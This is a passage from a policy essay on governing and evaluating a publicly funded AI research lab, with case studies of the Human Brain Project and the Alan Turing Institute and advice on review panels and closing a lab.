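Independent testers can be poorly informed. If they see only the finished model, they will find problems too late to fix them easily. The testing group should sit beside the main-path team and test saved versions of the model throughout training, but report to a different manager. This follows Morton's rule at Bell Labs of one barrier and one bond between groups, which here are the separate manager and the shared location.

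Who approves a release should depend on whether the lab can reverse it. The lab can withdraw a model it hosts within minutes, so the director can approve that kind of release after reading the test report. The lab can't recall open weights, so the head of testing should be able to stop their publication, and the director should have to persuade the board to override that decision.

Outside testers can catch problems that a lab's own staff have learned to overlook. The AI Security Institute already tests leading companies' models before release, and in October 2026 the British government announced roughly $160 million in extra funding for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company even if its rivals don't. A publicly funded lab should accept at least as much scrutiny.

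Before training starts, the lab should fix the length of the testing period, perhaps at four weeks from the end of post-training. If the period shrinks from one model to the next while the release dates stay the same, the technical head controls the tests in practice, regardless of whom the testers report to.

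## Judging progress and recognising failure

The governments that pay for a public lab will eventually have to decide whether to continue it, change it or close it. Their reviewers will probably find some good papers and a model that trails the leading ones, and neither is good evidence of how well the lab is run. A main path that keeps missing its targets probably has a management problem, but an exploratory team that fails may have done what the lab funded it to do. If reviewers judge both by the quality of the lab's models, the exploratory teams will look wasteful for years, and if they judge both by the number of new ideas, the main-path team will have a reason to put untested ideas into an expensive training run.

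### Measuring the main path

The fairest measure of the main path is how much capability it gets from its computing power, compared with models of the same date. Reviewers can express this as a ratio:

E = C_ref / C_lab

where C_lab is the computing power the lab spent on its model, and C_ref is the amount that a reference method needs to reach the same score. A value of 2 means that the lab needed half as much as the reference. The best reference is a family of open models in several sizes with published training details, because reviewers can then estimate C_ref from the family's curve even if none of its models has exactly the lab's score.

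For example, in small-scale tests, Apertus needed 46% fewer tokens than OLMo 2 at the smaller model size and 30% fewer at the larger. For models of equal size, computing power rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so these savings correspond to an E of about 1.9 and 1.4, respectively.

A lab's score depends heavily on the date of the reference. If public methods became twice as efficient every year, a lab that scored 1.4 against a year-old reference would score only 0.7 against a current one. Reviewers should compare the lab's model with the best open models available when the lab froze its design, which is fair to the team, and again with the best available on release day, which is the comparison users care about.

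A lab can inflate E by leaving out the computing power it spent on post-training and synthetic data. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, which benefits from another developer's computing power without counting it. Reviewers should ask for a full account of both. They should also compare the model's score with that of the best open model, as a percentage, on tests the lab has never seen, because a very efficient model may still be too weak for anyone to use. These measures should stay the same from one review to the next, unlike those in South Korea's national contest.

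### Counting exploratory ideas

For exploratory work, reviewers can count how many ideas the teams tested, how many they dropped and how many were adopted. A very high count can be as worrying as a very low one.

| Count | What qualifies | If it is very low | If it is very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | An experiment against a well-tuned standard method, with a written result | Teams wait too long for processors, or lack engineers | Teams are splitting one idea into several |
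| Ideas stopped | Someone ended the work and recorded why | Teams choose safe projects, or nobody dares to stop them | The gates may be rejecting good ideas |
| Ideas adopted | The main path or an outside group used the idea in a model it trained | The ideas are poor, or the main path ignores them | Teams are making small improvements for the main path |

Under the promotion ladder described earlier, a lab would test 100 ideas a year and stop about 95 before the third rung. It would be normal to have no adoptions in the first year, because an idea shown to work in December can't enter a large run until the following year, but having none by the end of the third year would be a serious problem.

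Any count that affects funding will tempt people to improve the count instead of the work. Reviewers can limit this by choosing ten stopped ideas at random and reading their records. A good record lets another researcher see what the team tried, at what scale, and why it stopped.

Government evaluations usually count jobs, investment and economic benefits. News Anyway's *UKRI evaluation finds £300 million quantum investment created 74 spinouts* (2026) describes a review of ten years of British spending on quantum technology. The review found more than 2,000 skilled jobs, £482 million of private investment, and benefits worth £547 million, some of them forecast for 2030 and 2031, against programme costs of £442 million. Such figures help a finance ministry compare programmes, but they come too late to help a lab correct its mistakes. They would also be hard to interpret for AI, where private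 money is plentiful and many of the jobs and companies might have appeared without public funding.

### Why a run of failures is weak evidence

Suppose again that each exploratory programme has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. The chance that ten programmes all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and for twenty it is about 12%. A well-run lab could therefore easily have no successes in its first ten programmes.

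Reviewers can also ask how much a run of failures should change their opinion. Suppose programmes succeed 2% of the time at a badly run lab and 10% of the time at a sound one, and reviewers initially see a 20% chance that the lab is badly run. Ten failures in a row should raise that figure to about 37%, and twenty to about 58%. Ten failures are a reason to look more closely, but the lab is still more likely to be sound than badly run.

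Waiting for conclusive evidence that a lab is failing would take too long. If each programme independently has a 10% chance of success, the lab must run 29 programmes before the chance that all of them fail drops below 5%. A lab that runs ten at a time, for two or three years each, would need six to nine years to complete that many. The European Future AI Initiative's private partners have promised support for only five years.

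The director of a bad lab could use the same arithmetic to blame bad luck indefinitely. Reviewers can learn more from individual ideas, because there are many more of them. If each of 100 ideas a year has a 4% chance of proving itself, as in the promotion ladder example, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance of a year with none is under 2%. The true chance is higher, because related ideas tend to fail together. Still, a year without a proven idea should lead reviewers to examine how the lab chooses and tests its ideas.

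### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project met many of its early targets while losing the support of its field. The EU launched it in October 2013 as one of its first two "flagships", or very large research collaborations, with a ten-year plan and a budget of €1 billion. The project originally aimed to build shared computing infrastructure and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", as quoted in the official final evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). Its first phase had €54 million for two and a half years to produce six prototype computing platforms (Ebell, 2016).

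A dispute began within months. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the project's three-person executive committee had cut cognitive and systems neuroscience, which study how the brain produces thought and behaviour. In July 2014 critics sent the European Commission an open letter that, according to Scientific American, quickly gathered more than 800 signatures from scientists. They wanted an evaluation of the project's governance and science, and an independent steering committee, and they threatened a boycott.

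Yet the Commission's review of the first year was positive. Human Brain Project (2015), a presentation to the project's funders, reported that the review found the project had met many of its expected goals. The review and the critics could both have been right, because the critics thought the goals themselves were wrong. Reviewers who only compare results with a plan will not notice that the plan has lost its supporters.

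In autumn 2014 the project's board appointed 27 people from inside and outside the project to a mediation process. In March 2015 all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. According to Pipa and colleagues, the scientific recommendations included choosing fewer activities, setting goals achievable in the time available, bringing back the excluded fields, and opening part of the budget to outside teams. Research Professional News reported that the mediators also warned about money, because EU funding had shrunk, the scientific goals had widened and national agencies were reluctant to become partners.

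The Human Brain Project's board voted to disband the executive committee in February 2015, before the mediators had published their report. The 22-member board would take the decisions itself, according to Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*. This answered the complaint that three people held too much power, but 22 people are too many to settle technical questions quickly.

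The project's response to the scientific advice is more disputed. Pipa and colleagues wrote that the project responded in full to the recommendations. But when the Commission signed the next contract, Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist who had served on the mediation committee, told Science|Business' *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract* that the project had adopted much of the governance advice, but that only a minor-to-modest part of the scientific advice had led to meaningful change. The project's later history partly supports both views. It brought back the excluded fields and started projects that scientists and engineers designed together, but it did not narrow its research to three areas until its last phase, which began in 2020.

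The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million, according to Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*. The final evaluation describes the total of €607 million as EU funding, but according to the project's own brochure, Human Brain Project (2023), it includes contributions from partners. The total was about 40% below the planned budget, and it was spread thinly across 155 institutions in 19 countries. An equal split would have given each institution about €390,000 a year, less than the €500,000 assumed earlier for one employee of a frontier lab, though actual shares varied.

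The evaluators praised a detailed digital atlas of the brain, a simulation of epileptic seizures that doctors were testing in a clinical trial, and EBRAINS, the research platform that the project left behind. They also acknowledged that the early conflict still partly divided the field. The project exceeded its targets on nine of 15 performance indicators, especially those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it, but these measure the platform's popularity rather than progress towards emulating the brain. The evaluators had also followed the project for years, and the Commission, which had funded it, published their report. Their assessment is good evidence that the project built useful tools, but weaker evidence that this was the best use of the money.

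### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute had a different problem, because its funder kept changing what it wanted. Britain created the institute in 2015 to work on data science and added AI two years later. A panel of outside experts examined it in 2023 for EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), found strong evidence of high-quality research, and recommended multi-year funding of at least £15 million a year for core costs.

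It also found serious weaknesses in how the institute worked. Under the founding agreement, every board member could veto decisions, and the board involved itself in daily operations. The founding universities still had a veto although they no longer paid towards core costs. The panel struggled to find out how the institute had used its core grant and received no financial plan for the next five years. Outside researchers disagreed about whether a single university could have done much of the institute's work.

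The panel also criticised the funder, EPSRC, for providing core funding one year at a time for the previous couple of years, which made it very risky for the institute to plan longer programmes. The panel set four conditions for further money, covering governance, strategy, implementation and finances. It warned UKRI not to use the same founding model elsewhere without understanding its consequences.

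In March 2024 the government announced £100 million over five years for the Alan Turing Institute's work on health, the environment and defence, according to Innovate UK's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*. By the end of the year, 93 employees had signed a letter expressing no confidence in the institute's leaders. In April 2025 its chief scientist said that only 22 of 104 projects would continue, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

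That July, 16 months after the five-year award, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to tell the institute to put defence, national security and sovereign capabilities first. He suggested new leadership and made further investment depend on the results. He acknowledged that the institute was independent, but argued that its reliance on public money made value for money imperative (Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September (Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025)).

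Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta* later attributed the closure, spin-out or completion of 78 projects to Kyle's letter. But the chief scientist had announced deep cuts three months earlier, so the letter can't have caused all the upheaval. The government also had a reasonable case, since 104 projects were probably too many for one institute to do well. But it should not have changed the mission so soon after a five-year award, because researchers deciding whether to join will now trust such awards less.

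A midterm review of the Alan Turing Institute in April 2026 found clear scientific excellence but considered strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The reviewers wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. They also told the institute to reinstate external scientific advice and to agree a value-for-money framework with EPSRC. The last recommendation suggests that the institute and its funder had no shared way to measure value for money.

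In October 2026 the new head, George Williamson, said that Britain could own intellectual property and build smaller models for start-ups instead of trying to match the largest companies, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*. The same month, the institute advertised for a senior scientist in "sovereign language modelling". On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers saw "positive progress", after some critics had called for the institute to close. The institute's new plan had been due only in September, so the reviewers could judge changes in management but hardly any research done under it.

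### Early signs and remedies

The open letter about the Human Brain Project came only nine months after the project's launch. The Turing Institute's founding agreement gave board members vetoes, but the official review that objected to them came eight years later. Reviewers should therefore read a lab's founding documents in its first year, before there are any results to judge.

| Early sign | What it probably indicates | Remedy |
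|---|---|---|
| Most exploratory ideas pass the first gate | Teams are drifting to safe projects | Raise the standard, and reserve places for ideas that divide experts |
| A typical partner's share pays for one or two people | The lab is spreading money by country or partner | Fund fewer sites, and let partners compete for defined tasks |
| Computing power goes unused for two quarters in a row | Slow approval if teams are waiting, or too few engineers or ready ideas if they are not | Shorten the approval process, or hire before asking for more hours |
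| A funder imposes a new mission between reviews | The agreement does not protect the lab from changing politics | Require a year's notice, and make the funder pay to wind down the old work |
| Respected researchers in the field refuse to take part | The plan has lost support that it needs | Hear the critics privately, and open part of the budget to them |
| Nobody can trace what the core grant paid for | The lab can't compare the value of its activities | Publish spending by activity before the next payment |
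| Outside scientific advice stops | The lab has no one to challenge its assumptions | Restore the advisers before approving the next plan |

None of these signs is enough reason to close a lab. Unused computing power, for example, is normal in the first months, when the lab has few staff. But if a lab with 100 million GPU-hours a year left a fifth of them unused, it would waste $30 million to $60 million a year at the rental prices used earlier, about the cost of the final training run of a mid-sized model.

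A drift toward safe projects is the hardest problem to detect because it makes a lab's results look better. Reviewers can ask each team which of its current ideas is most likely to fail. A team that can't name one has probably stopped taking risks.

### Who should review the lab, and how often

The panel that reviewed the Turing Institute is a good model. It had a chair, six other outside experts and an EPSRC adviser, and worked from May to December 2023. UKRI auditors examined the institute's governance and spending separately, so the scientists on the panel could concentrate on the research. The two reviews reached similar conclusions. EPSRC staff ran the panel's administration, which could have discouraged criticism of EPSRC, although the panel did criticise it.

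For a lab that belongs to several countries, a review panel of about eight should include at least two people who have trained large models and two who work on other methods. It should also include someone from an organisation meant to use the results and a researcher who has publicly criticised the lab. Nobody whose institute receives money from the lab should serve. Replacing half the members at each review would keep some people who remember the lab's earlier promises without leaving the assessment to people who have grown attached to it.

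The UK's new university labs and SPRIND's start-ups face decisions after about six or seven months, which is long enough to judge a plan or a small experiment. A lab with a main path needs more time because it completes only about one large training run a year. The panel should spend a day or two each year on the figures for both kinds of work, and review the lab fully in the third year, when the founders must also decide on renewal. The founding agreement should allow an extra review if the lab misses two freeze dates in a row, a funder wants to change the mission, or a large share of senior staff leaves within a few months.

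Reviewers need to talk to people who left the lab and people who turned down its offers, because current staff may be reluctant to criticise their managers. They should also check whether the governments delivered the computing time and money they promised. A thorough review costs little compared with a lab. UKRI paid a consultancy £196,101 to evaluate about £300 million of quantum spending, which is less than 0.1% of the amount evaluated.

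The two sets of measures can lead to different decisions.

| | Exploratory work is healthy | Exploratory work is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Main path is healthy | Continue | Keep the main path, and replace the people who choose and stop exploratory teams |
| Main path is weak | Stop the large training runs, adapt open models, and keep the exploratory teams | Replace the leadership once, or close the lab |

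Reviewers should compare the lab with other uses of next year's money and ignore what governments have already spent. They should also ask whether companies now do the same work openly and cheaply. If they do, closing the lab may be right even if it is well run.

### Closing a lab without losing its people and data

The Human Brain Project ended on schedule and the Turing Institute survived, so neither shows how to close a lab early. The Human Brain Project does show how to hand over its work. By the end, EBRAINS, a non-profit association in Brussels, was coordinating the whole project, so the data and tools already had an organisation to look after them. In January 2024 the Commission began a €38 million follow-up project to develop the platform's services until 2026. That is about 6% of the original project's cost, a modest price for keeping a platform with about 8,500 returning users.

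An early closure is harder because the best people start leaving as soon as they hear rumours. The founders can reduce these departures by offering all staff the six months' pay suggested earlier for teams that the lab stops. For 160 people at €500,000 a year, that would cost €40 million. Saving this over five years would take a tenth of the European lab's possible cash budget. The member states could instead promise to cover the cost if they close the lab, leaving the cash for research.

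If the lab is closing, it should stop its large training runs first, since they use the most computing power and their results would come too late. It can then use the processors for smaller experiments that are close to finishing. Moving whole teams is better than helping people find jobs one by one, because much of a team's value lies in its members' experience of working together. Universities and research institutes could take over exploratory teams with their remaining funding, equipment and code. Doctoral students need a guarantee that someone will supervise and pay them until they finish.

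Engineers who know how to run large training jobs will have many offers from companies, and the lab can't stop them from leaving. It can offer them a bonus for staying a few months to document their work, and a national computing centre could hire some of them permanently.

Storing the results is cheap, since even a large model's weights fit on a few ordinary disks. It is harder to preserve what people need to use them, such as the training code, data mix, settings and records of failed experiments. The lab should give this archive to a named institution and ask two or three engineers who did not build the model to train a small version from it. If they can't, the archive is incomplete, but the people who could fix it may still work at the lab.

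Some material can't go into a public archive. Licences for training data may forbid a transfer or end when the lab does, so the lab should negotiate transfer rights when it first buys the data. A government testing body could keep any model that the board considers too dangerous to publish, or the lab could delete it. For everything else, the lab should publish a list of the ideas it tested and why it dropped each one, so that other researchers don't repeat the same failures.
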